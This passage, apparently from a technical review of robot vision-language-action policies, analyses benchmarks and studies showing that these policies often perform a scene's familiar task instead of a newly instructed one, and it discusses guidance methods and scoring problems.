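People usually collect robot demonstrations by performing the same task many times in a fixed scene, as Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out. The image alone is then enough to identify the task, as in the case that Chen and colleagues worked out. Lian and colleagues express this with conditional mutual information, the amount by which the instruction ℓ reduces uncertainty about the action a for a policy that already has the image v:

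I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

When each scene has only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene provides. In a scene with ten equally common instructions, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, so the instruction can add up to about 3.3 bits.

Lian and colleagues conclude that one-task scenes prevent a policy from learning to depend on language. The inequality supports only the weaker conclusion that these scenes don't require it to learn this, so something other than the data must determine which cue the policy uses.

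An experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* suggests that earlier training can decide whether a robot model follows the instruction or a competing visual cue. The researchers fine-tuned a model on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, and painted a square in the corner of every image whose colour identified the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed in the test, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for a control policy trained without squares. The paper's explanation is that the base model could already use instructions when fine-tuning began, so it didn't need to learn the squares. In LIBERO's Object suite, by contrast, the competing cue is the arrangement of objects, which the model's image network already represented.

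### Fifty new instructions

LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks in four suites, and each model attempts every task 50 times:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that used to stand in the background.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) gives longer tasks that involve new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were absent from fine-tuning.

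Fang and colleagues score each run on grounding (whether the gripper touches the target object) and success (whether the robot finishes the task). They apply both measures to the instructed task, which they label "Faithful", and to the scene's original training task, which they label "Biased". The labels correspond roughly to faithful and default outcomes.

They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion parameters; π0, with 3 billion; its successor π0.5; and X-VLA, with 0.9 billion. These are the averages over the four suites:

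| Model | Faithful grounding | Biased grounding | Faithful success | Biased success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four models completed the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT comes closest to pure default-goal collapse. On CF-Object, it completed the old task in 97.6% of runs, almost as often as it completes ordinary Object tasks when instructed to (98.4%). The new instruction barely affected which task it did or how well it did it.

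Results varied widely between suites. Most of X-VLA's 13.8% average comes from CF-Long, where it completed the instructed task in 47.6% of runs. It averaged about 2.5% in the other three suites. π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of runs on CF-Spatial but only 6.0% on CF-Object. A benchmark with a different mix of suites could therefore rank the models differently.

### Runs that touch both objects

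The two grounding rates are not shares of the same whole, because the gripper can touch both objects in one run. For π0 on CF-Spatial they are 70.9% and 37.1%, which add up to 108%. If x is the percentage of runs in which it touched both objects, the percentage in which it touched neither is

100 − (70.9 + 37.1 − x) = x − 8.

These rates imply that π0 touched both objects in 8% to 37.1% of runs and neither in 0% to 29.1%. Because the rates give only ranges, they don't show how many of π0's runs were capability failures. They also don't distinguish runs where the arm brushed past the old object on its way to the right one from runs where it brushed past the right object on its way to the old one.

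Recording only the first grasp avoids the double counting. Zhang and colleagues did this when they reran three of the suites on π0.5:

| Suite | Touched the instructed object (Fang and colleagues) | First closed on it (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 39.3% | 30.3% |
| CF-Object | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| CF-OOD | 20.7% | 15.5% |

Success rates in the two studies differed by less than half a point in every suite, so the gap in the table probably comes from the scoring. Some of the touches counted as faithful grounding were late or accidental. Running the same scenes with a blank instruction would show how often the gripper touches the target without being told to. Fang and colleagues mapped π0.5's grasps on CF-Spatial tasks with no instruction, and the grasps centred on the training object. With the new instruction, the grasps spread over both objects, so the instruction had some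 effect.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* instead uses a program to check which task's end condition the robot has met. When the researchers gave π0.5 the instruction for another object in LIBERO's Object scenes, it completed the instructed task in 28% of runs, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%. These categories don't overlap, although the last one still mixes capability failures with other outcomes. On CF-Object, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 5.8% of runs and the old one in 66.8%. Both tests asked a public version of the model for a different object in a familiar scene. The results probably depend heavily on which objects the new instructions name and where those objects are.

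### Taking the instruction away

A simpler test of the vision shortcut is to leave the instruction blank. If the robot still carries out the scene's usual task, the scene must be enough to produce it. Fang and colleagues ran this test on the original LIBERO tasks. The table gives success with the instruction and then without it:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% → 83.2% | 98.4% → 98.2% | 97.9% → 10.0% | 94.5% → 85.0% |
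| π0 | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 95.8% → 3.4% | 85.2% → 15.6% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% → 68.2% | 98.2% → 56.6% | 98.0% → 10.2% | 92.4% → 71.6% |

On Goal, all three models fail without an instruction because one scene serves ten tasks. A robot that always completes the same task will succeed in 10% of runs, and so will one that completes a randomly chosen task each time. The success rate doesn't distinguish these two behaviors, but the check on end conditions does. With an empty or nonsensical instruction, OpenVLA-OFT carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. π0.5 also fell back on a single task. π0's 3.4% success rate is too low for a robot that reliably completes even one of the ten tasks.

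The same architecture follows instructions well when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of runs when the instruction was switched to another of the ten Goal tasks, but in only 0 to 1% when the instruction was switched in Object scenes. A single policy trained on all four suites showed the same contrast, so the difference doesn't come from having a separate model for each suite. However, fine-tuning had included all ten Goal tasks in that scene, so the 97% shows that the policy can choose among trained tasks but doesn't test whether it can follow an instruction new to the scene.

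Fang and colleagues say that all three models retain high performance without language. That is reasonable for OpenVLA-OFT, which averages 69.1%, and for π0.5, at 51.7%, but not for π0, at 18.5%. π0's low score doesn't mean that its images lacked clues to the task. Lian and colleagues trained another VLA without any instructions, and it succeeded in 90.2% of Spatial runs, 99.6% of Object runs and 86.0% of Long runs, but only 9.8% of Goal runs. A model that has always had instructions may handle a blank one badly just because blank instructions are unfamiliar. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0 scored 43.4% on Object with a generic command such as "do something", so the kind of empty instruction also seems to matter.

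π0 also shows why this test can't replace a conflict trial. It performs poorly without an instruction, which might suggest that it pays close attention to language. Yet on LIBERO-CF it completed the old task in 45.0% of runs and the instructed one in 9.6%. A model may need some instruction in order to act without doing what the instruction asks, for instance because the words call up a familiar movement.

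Scores from tests with corrupted instructions can also mislead. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy that received a meaningless string of letters picked up the salad dressing almost exactly as it had in training. Under the benchmark's usual rule this is a success, since the robot completed the scene's task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a steering method that raised π0's Object score under the generic command from 43.4% to 96.2%. The robot is carrying out a specific task that nobody requested, though someone who wants a robot to cope with garbled speech may welcome this. LIBERO-CF would count the same behaviour as biased.

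The size of the effect also varies between studies. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on Object with a blank instruction and that its performance dropped significantly only on Long. Fang and colleagues found that performance fell by less than 10 points on Long and collapsed on Goal. The two studies' results agree on Object, where the layout reveals the task.

### Taking the training object away

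Fang and colleagues built a competence control, CF-Focused, by removing the training task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and keeping the new instructions.

| Model | Faithful grounding, object present | Faithful grounding, object removed | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 25.1 of 93.2 |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 21.8 of 29.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 29.2 of 60.7 |
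| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 25.4 of 61.0 |

With the old object present, the models failed to touch the right one in 61% of runs on average. Removing the old object cut that failure rate to about 36% and doubled average success from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models were therefore capable of more than they showed in the original scenes, just as Packard and McGaugh's rats still knew where the food was when they repeated their turn.

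Removing the old object helped the three models by very different amounts, which the average doesn't show. It recovered about three quarters of the missing points for π0, half for π0.5 and only a quarter for OpenVLA-OFT. For π0, most of the shortfall seems to have depended on the old object being present. OpenVLA-OFT still missed the right object in 68% of runs after the removal, so either it often couldn't find that object or something other than the old object was drawing it away.

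The second possibility is serious because a policy can keep reaching for an object's usual place even when the object is gone. *LIBERO-PRO* describes a policy that kept making its grasping movement where the salad dressing usually stood after the researchers had removed the dressing. If OpenVLA-OFT did the same in CF-Focused, some of the remaining 36 points also come from default behaviour, and removing the object would have only partly removed the frequent goal's influence.

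The 25 recovered points are not a clean measure of that pull either. Removing an object makes the scene less cluttered, so the right object may be easier to see and reach. The gripper is also more likely to touch the right object by accident, particularly if the arm reaches the old place, which is now empty, and keeps moving. The missing object may also make the scene look less like the one in training, which could weaken the habit without making the new instruction clearer.

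Success rates give some evidence of such side effects. Of the tasks in which π0.5 touched the right object, it completed about 62% with the old object present and about 79% with it removed, assuming that every completed task began with such a touch. Removing the old object therefore seems to have helped the robot even after it had found the right one. Perhaps the arm no longer turned back towards the old object or had more room to work.

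Two more versions of the scene would help separate these explanations. In one, the experimenter removes a background object instead, which reduces the clutter but leaves the old target in place. In the other, the experimenter replaces the old target with an unfamiliar object of the same size, so the clutter stays the same. Recording where the gripper first closes would also show how many of the remaining failures are grasps at an empty place.

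### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a correction called counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which works while the robot is running. At each step, one branch predicts an action from the image and the instruction, and another predicts one from the image alone. CAG combines them:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

Here a_cond is the prediction with the instruction, a_uncond is the prediction without it, and ω sets the guidance strength. When ω is 0, the robot ignores the instruction, and when ω is 1, it acts as it would without CAG. Larger values amplify the difference the instruction makes.

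Suppose a model would move the gripper 10 cm to the right when given only the image, and 4 cm to the right when also given an instruction to take an object on the left. With ω at 1.5, the gripper moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10), or 1 cm to the right. With ω at 3, it moves 8 cm to the left. The formula doesn't include the object's position, so if the object were only 2 cm to the left, the 8 cm movement would overshoot it by 6 cm.

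The idea comes from a method for steering image generators. Bayes' rule splits the policy's choice into two factors:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor is how likely an action is in this scene, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. Guidance raises the second factor to the power ω. If both branches predicted normal distributions with the same spread, the most likely action would then be exactly a_CAG. That assumption doesn't hold when a robot could sensibly go either left or right, and Fang and colleagues describe their formula as a heuristic.

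They tried two ways of getting the prediction without an instruction. The training-free version runs the same VLA with a blank instruction. The other uses a second model fine-tuned on images and actions alone. For π0.5, the averages on LIBERO-CF were:

| Version | Faithful grounding | Biased grounding | Faithful success | Biased success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
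| Training-free CAG | 40.5% | 59.8% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| CAG with a second model | 46.3% | 52.2% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Image generators usually train one network to predict both with and without text by omitting the text at random. When Fang and colleagues randomly omitted instructions while training π0.5, faithful grounding on CF-Spatial fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with guidance. They attribute the fall to weaker language conditioning. Each demonstration without an instruction would have further trained the network to infer the task from the scene.

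### What guidance left unsolved

Even with the better version of CAG, π0.5 completed the old task more often than the instructed one. OpenVLA-OFT's faithful success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. X-VLA's rose from 13.8% to 19.5% with the training-free version, but X-VLA also completed the old task slightly more often than before.

Guidance turned some biased successes into faithful ones, but it turned more of them into runs that completed neither task. For π0, the training-free version cut biased success from 45.0% to 27.6%, while faithful success stayed at 9.6%. Assuming no run completed both tasks, the share of π0.5's runs that completed neither rose from about 26% to 40% with the training-free version and 42% with the second model.

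Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the robot lacks, and the results on unfamiliar objects are consistent with this. With the second model, π0.5 touched the right object in 36.4% of CF-OOD runs, up from 20.7%, but finished only 10.3% of the tasks. They also found that too much guidance makes movements less accurate, so they chose ω separately for each model, using 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

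Zhang and colleagues confirmed the benefit for π0.5 in the three suites they reran. Success rose from 12.3% to 17.9% with the training-free version and to 19.0% with the second model. But on the original LIBERO tasks, where the scene and the instruction agree, the training-free version lowered average success from 96.7% to 87.7%. Success fell most on long tasks, from 92.4% to 73.0%, and on one of them it fell from 70% to 8%. Fang and colleagues had found, in smaller tests on a real arm, that guidance with a second model preserved performance on familiar tasks.

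Guidance can also strengthen a model's tendency to send the arm to where the named object stood in training, because the difference between the two predictions includes every effect of the instruction on the movement. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they put butter in the alphabet soup's usual place and asked π0.5 for the soup. Without guidance, the gripper first closed on the soup in 21 of 50 runs. With training-free guidance, it did so in 5, and in most of the others it closed on the butter.

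Their own method strengthens the part of the instruction's effect that passes through the image and removes the part that bypasses the image. It brought the success rate in the three LIBERO-CF suites to 18.2%, hardly higher than with training-free CAG, but kept average success on the original tasks at 95.2%.

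## Robots asked for a different object on the same table

Some of LIBERO-CF's instructions changed the target and also made the task longer or named an unfamiliar object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the target. For example, they replaced an instruction to put the ketchup in the basket with one to put the milk there, and kept the scene, the type of movement and the destination the same. The milk was visible and within reach, and the training data for LIBERO's Object suite covered every object that a new instruction could name.

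The experiments covered two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. The two VLAs were also tested on real robots in six scenes.

Jiang and colleagues scored each run on two measures. "Tend" records whether the robot made a committed approach to an object or tried to handle it, and "success" records whether it completed the task. The original target is the object named in the scene's usual instruction.

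| Model and setting | Tend: original target | Tend: requested object | Success: original target | Success: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
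| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |

All the models mostly produced default outcomes, and learning to predict images did not prevent this. The paper does not state how many runs the percentages come from. The real-robot percentages would all fit 120 runs per model, in which case π0.5 would have gone for the requested object in 13 runs and the original target in 97. Because there were only six scenes, those runs would be weaker evidence than 120 independent runs.

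In simulation, π0.5 completed neither task in about 19% of runs. Its two "tend" rates, which measure how often it approached each object, add up to 99.5%, so it moved toward one of the two objects in nearly all of those runs, usually the original target. Completion rates alone could make these runs look like capability failures. With the usual instruction, π0.5 completes nearly all Object tasks, so the new name seems to have disrupted its movement more often than it redirected it.

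### The old object or the old place

Zhang and colleagues found that a robot that goes to the wrong object may be following the scene or the place it remembers for the named object. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the target is always in one of two places in LIBERO-Object's training data. They replaced the object's name in the same way for π0.5 and another VLA, StarVLA, and recorded which object the robot first moved by at least 5 cm.

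When the requested object was in the other of the two target places, π0.5 moved it first in 99 of 100 runs and StarVLA in all 100. When it was somewhere that never held a target in training, π0.5 moved it first in only 49 of 400 runs and StarVLA in none. In most of these runs (295 for π0.5 and 391 for StarVLA), the robot went to the place where the requested object stands in its own training task.

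Because there are only two target places, the original target will often now be in the remembered one. Jiang and colleagues would then count the run as a preference for the original target, just as they would if the robot had ignored the name.

Li and colleagues added the count of remembered places after seeing the data. They note that training included no grasps at the other four places, so some failures there may reflect a missing skill. π0.5 also followed the new name more often in their study, where it moved the requested object first in 148 of 500 runs (about 30%), than in Jiang and colleagues' test, where it approached the requested object in 13% of runs. The studies' different scoring rules may not explain the whole gap.

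### Nonsense instructions

A policy can ignore a valid request and still be sensitive to language. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing either the object words with random nouns or the whole instruction with a random sentence, for instance about a rusty umbrella beside a lake. They still scored success on the original task. These are π0.5's results on LIBERO:

| Suite | Usual instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
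|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

Random sentences lowered success for all four models in every suite. The wording therefore affects what the robot does, but an unfamiliar sentence could disrupt its movements even if the robot did not understand the usual one.

The small effect of random nouns on Object is hard to interpret because the program replaced only words from a list of 45. The list includes "basket" but not "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "juice" or "dressing", so if the program worked as described, half of the suite's ten targets kept their names.

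Jiang and colleagues also measured how much a new instruction changes the action that the network is preparing. They took the camera images and robot states from one successful run per model, fed them back with other instructions, and decoded an action at each layer. The measure is the mean squared difference from the action decoded with the original instruction:

D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_original‖².

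Here â is the decoded action and d is the number of values in it. Naming another visible object changed the action more than naming an absent one did, and random sentences changed it most. But D doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so a 1 cm shift towards the milk gives the same value as a 1 cm shift away from it. A large D therefore doesn't mean that the robot is closer to following the request.

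### What a probe can recover

The name of the requested object might get lost inside the network before it can affect the choice. To check, Jiang and colleagues ran π0.5 and GR00T on 60 combinations of scene and requested object in simulation and 36 in the real world. For each combination, they averaged the network's internal states at the positions of the instruction's words. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict the named object from these averages. The probe was almost always right on combinations kept back for testing.

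The object's name is therefore still present in the network's states, but the test was easy to pass. The instructions differed only in that name, and the probe read the states at the words that contained it, so a network that copied each word from layer to layer without ever using it would also pass. The probe did just as well on the models before fine-tuning, when they had not yet learned these tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot show that the policy uses the information or has matched the name to the right object in the image. A probe for the requested object's position, applied to the part of the network that generates movement, would come closer to testing whether the policy has made that match.

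Testing whether a policy uses the information requires changing that information and observing the behaviour, as Mini and colleagues did when they edited the channels that tracked the cheese. Li and colleagues tried this on Motus, another world-action model, by replacing its internal representation of the future with one from a run that had a different instruction. The predicted actions changed, but on average they moved only 0.56 mm closer to favouring the other run's target. The 95% interval ran from just below zero to 1.3 mm, so there is no good evidence that the replacement transferred the goal.

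Jiang and colleagues offer two further observations about why the name has so little control. By a measure based on attention, the instruction contributed 25.6% to 27.9% of the input to π0.5's action generator on LIBERO. This share says little about control, since a single word can settle which object to take. Fine-tuning also changed what the internal states at the instruction's words depend on. For each of 12 patterns in these states, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation only the requested object explains:

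U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene alone),

where R² is the share of variation that a regression on those labels accounts for. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning lowered this quantity for all 12 patterns and raised the corresponding one for the scene. That fits a policy in which the scene has come to dominate, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the change causes the failures.

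### Asking for every object in turn

A robot may choose the correct object once by luck or because it already prefers that object. In their main test, Li and colleagues therefore restart a scene from the same state once for each of its k candidate objects, naming a different one each time. The robot passes only if the first object it moves in every run is the named one. A robot that always picks the same object can never pass, and one that picks at random passes with probability k⁻ᵏ, which is 25% for two objects and 3.7% for three.

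The test used ten scenes built from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Ten policies passed in 39 of 1,000 states (3.9%), while random choice would average 16%. An agent based on the language model GPT-6 controlled the same robot through software tools and passed in 44 of 50 states, so the requests were feasible.

The scenes were new to the policies, which could have affected their behavior, so Li and colleagues repeated the test on unmodified training tasks. The demonstrations for these tasks always begin with the red block. When asked for the blue block, five of the six policies moved the red block first in 99 of their 100 combined runs and never moved the blue block first. The sixth policy, π0.5, had learned from the same demonstrations but moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs, so the demonstrations may contribute to the habit but do not make it inevitable.

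### Changing the destination

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) also changed other parts of the instruction. They added 59 tasks to unmodified LIBERO scenes and ran π0.5 on each one 20 times. It succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the 40 original tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed | New tasks | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| The destination | 13 | 0 of 260 |
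| The description that picks out one of several similar objects | 5 | 11 of 100 |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

Hou and Zhao conclude from the 0% success rate that the model never redirects to a new destination. Success rates can't establish this, because a robot that carried the bowl towards the right place and dropped it would also score zero. Success on individual tasks with a new object ranged from 0% to 80%, so the overall rate of 29.3% may not describe any particular task well.

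They then fine-tuned π0.5 on some of the new tasks. After training on a single task, it succeeded in nine of ten runs. This shows that the robot could learn the movement, but a policy trained on only one task can succeed without using the instruction. After training on one original and five new tasks, it succeeded in 14 of 50 runs (28%) on the new ones, not far above the 20% it would get by picking one of the five at random and carrying it out perfectly. Adding the other 39 original tasks to the training reduced this to 2 of 50.

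Hou and Zhao see a fundamental limit on how well such models learn varied instructions. But they fine-tuned the model on a single graphics card and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the results may partly reflect how they trained it.

### Scenes where only the words identify the object

Another approach is to design scenes so that the task can't be predicted from the scene alone. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) generate scenes in which the robot could take any of several objects and only the instruction specifies which one. In one type of task, the target stands among five objects of other kinds. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them in new scenes.

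They also tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes, using a target replacement like that of Jiang and colleagues. With the original instruction, the gripper came close to the named object in 74% of runs and lifted it in 48%. When the instruction named another object in the scene, the gripper came close to that object in 72% of runs and lifted it in 53%. An arm that went to one of the six objects at random would approach the right one about 17% of the time.

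The same model that mostly took the original target in LIBERO-Object could thus switch objects when asked. But these scenes were new, so no object in them had become the usual target. Like a competence control, the result shows that π0.5 can take the named object when no frequent goal competes with it. It doesn't show whether this training would help the model take the named object instead of a usual target.

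The instruction determined which object the arm reached for, but not whether it moved. When the instruction was blank or named an absent object, the gripper still approached something in 99% to 100% of runs and lifted something in about 65%. An experimenter who counted any successful grasp would have missed this.

Spatial descriptions were harder. When the instruction identified the target by its position, such as to the left of another object, and the scene contained two objects of the right kind, π0.5 approached the correct one in 46% of runs, GR00T in 50% and Motus in 51%. Choosing between the two at random would give 50%, so these policies had apparently not learned to use the spatial relation.

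### A direction against a picture

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's recorded joint state fixed, and checked whether the predicted movement ended up on the side the instruction named. Each condition had 100 cases, and random movement would score 0.50.

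| Image | Share of movements in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 0.98 |
| None | 0.63 |
| Another from the same scene | 0.66 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 |

The last figure is well below 0.50. If the cases are independent, chance would produce a score that low only about 0.2% of the time, so some movements must have followed the opposing image. The policy made some use of the words, since it did somewhat better than chance without any image.

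It is less clear that the policy should have followed the words. Some instructions tell the robot to move down towards the target, but an image from an upward movement may show the target above the gripper, in which case no movement satisfies the whole instruction. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem because the robot could have carried out every new request in full.

Lin and colleagues respond by training policies on instructions and movements, without images, before ordinary training. Adding this stage and mixing its data with standard robot data raised average success by up to 17.8 percentage points in simulation and 45.0 on real robots, compared with skipping the stage. These rates were measured on ordinary tasks, where a policy can succeed even if it would not follow the instruction when the instruction and the scene conflict.

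### Adding the instructions that nobody gave

A robot that has only ever driven straight down a corridor has no reason to attend to the instruction there. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add the missing alternatives to existing recordings without collecting new ones:

1. A program splits each recorded run into short movements such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At the points between them, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done, as a full instruction and a matching short command.
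3. A simpler policy, trained only on short commands, produces the movement.
4. The new instruction and movement become an alternative ending to the recorded run.

After this, the same image appears in training with several instructions that require different actions. Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on the quantity that Lian and colleagues used, the information that an instruction ℓ adds about the action a once the policy has the image o:

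I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

Here c is the short command. Pairing an image with more commands raises the first term. The second term stays near zero when the instruction determines the command. Glossop and colleagues describe the link between this bound and their method as heuristic.

In navigation tests with 27 instructions in three environments, the policy trained on the extended data outperformed one trained without it by 27%, and the reported gain was the same size for a robot arm choosing among distracting objects. These results are more encouraging than Hou and Zhao's results from adding new tasks to familiar scenes. CAST adds alternatives throughout the recordings, whereas most of Hou and Zhao's 45-task training set still consisted of the original tasks. This may partly explain the difference in results, but it can't fully explain it, because π0.5 also did poorly when five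 of its six training tasks were new.

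## Sorting failed robot runs by the task they carried out

A success rate counts a run as a failure whether the robot dropped the requested object or delivered a different one. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled what π0.5 did in 381 runs on altered LIBERO tasks. In most runs, the robot carried out behaviour it had learned in training, though not always the task it had learned for that scene.

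### Which changes call for a new action

Chen and colleagues measured success rates on LIBERO-PRO, which changes LIBERO's instructions, objects and layouts in controlled ways. The indicator Δ_a, introduced earlier, equals 1 when such a change requires a different action. A second indicator applies to a lookup policy, which acts on the trained instruction nearest to the one it has received:

k(ℓ) = arg min over j of d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)),

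where the ℓ_j are the trained instructions, f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d is the distance between two such lists. Then

Δ_k = 1 if k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

If two objects swap places and the instruction stays the same, Δ_k is 0 and Δ_a is 1. A lookup policy then repeats the old movement and fails. If the instruction is for a different task, Δ_a is again 1, but Δ_k can be 0 or 1. The policy repeats the old task if Δ_k is 0 and switches to another trained task, which may not be the one requested, if Δ_k is 1.

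π0.5 had these success rates:

| Change | Δ_k | Δ_a | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.4% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| New appearance of an object | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 88.8% | 66.8% |
| Swapped positions | 0 | 1 | 46.6% | 18.2% | 34.2% | 9.4% |
| Different task requested | 0 or 1 | 1 | 53.0% | 11.0% | 21.2% | 17.0% |

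In every suite, both changes that required a new action reduced success more than either change that did not. GR00T N1.7 showed the same pattern and almost never succeeded after a swap. A new appearance still lowered π0.5's success rate on Long by 25 points, so some failures after a swap or a new request may also come from a general loss of skill.

Chen and colleagues had to repair the benchmark before they could test new requests. LIBERO-PRO's released code scored the new task but gave the policy the old instruction, so a robot that followed its instruction would have appeared to ignore the new request. They corrected this on advice from the benchmark's maintainers. They also wrote a program that read the new instruction and moved the arm using the objects' true positions. It completed 90 of 100 runs with new requests on Object, so most of those tasks were feasible, but π0.5 succeeded in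 11%.

### What the robot did instead

For the 381 labelled runs, Chen and colleagues made their own alterations, such as changing the verb in the instruction or moving the target by 10 cm. An annotator compared each run with the original task, the altered task and the other tasks from training. The labels fall into five groups:

- **Source task:** the robot carries out the original task, or nearly does. This is a default outcome.
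- **Other task:** it carries out a different trained task that nobody requested, which is an other-goal outcome.
- **Hybrid:** it joins parts of different tasks, for instance by completing a movement from one and then starting a movement from another.
- **Correct or near-correct:** it does what the altered instruction or scene requires, or nearly does.
- **Collapse:** it does nothing coherent, which is a capability failure.

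| Suite | Source task | Other task | Hybrid | Correct or near-correct | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The robot repeated the source task in 52% of runs and did another trained task in 15%. Including the hybrids, it followed familiar behaviour in 69% of runs. It followed or nearly followed the changed requirement in 27% and collapsed in 4%. GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests and collapsed in 13%.

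These shares depend on which alterations the researchers chose. In 90 of the 381 runs, the researchers either moved the target by 10 cm or reworded the description of its location, so familiar behaviour could still be right. In the other 291 runs, the share of familiar behaviour rises to 87% and the share of correct or near-correct runs falls to 10%, which is the better estimate of how often π0.5 changed its behaviour when it had to.

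A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs. On whether a run followed familiar behaviour, the two agreed 90.6% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.78, which implies a p_e of about 58%. On the full set of seven finer labels, which separate exact from approximate matches, the annotators agreed in only 73.5% of runs.

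Chen and colleagues also checked the Goal labels automatically. For each of 99 runs labelled as the source task or another task, a program found the training demonstration with the most similar movement of the gripper and objects. In 87 of the runs, that demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named. This supports the annotator's choice between tasks, but it doesn't establish that a run copied a trained task, because the program always finds a nearest demonstration, even if the match is poor.

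### What the shared scene reveals

The robot did another trained task in 59 runs, 44 of them in Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. When the researchers changed two or more parts of a Goal instruction, the robot did another trained task in 21 of 30 runs, repeated the source task in 7 and never did what the instruction asked. When they changed only the verb, it repeated the source task in 27 of 33 runs.

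Chen and colleagues argue that a policy that ignored language would mostly have stayed with the source task. The case against such a policy is stronger in Goal, because the scene gives no clue to which task's instruction the researchers had altered. A policy that ignored the words would therefore do the same task every time. It would match the source task in about one run in ten if the tests covered the ten tasks evenly, but π0.5 repeated the source task in 55 of 120 runs. Many of those runs must have depended on the words that the altered instruction still shared with the original, so a default outcome in Goal is often evidence that language affected the robot.

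The same label is less informative in the other suites, where the layout also identifies the source task. In those suites, the robot repeated the source task in 145 of 261 runs and carried out another task in only 15. Either the scene or the leftover words could explain this pattern. A small test on Long suggests that the words matter there too. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with one from a different task, the robot repeated the source task in 3 of 12 runs.

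Chen and colleagues call the failure instruction-action binding. The instruction selects a familiar family of movements, and vision adjusts how the robot performs them, but the policy doesn't combine the two to determine which action the request requires in the current scene.

### Following the wrong object

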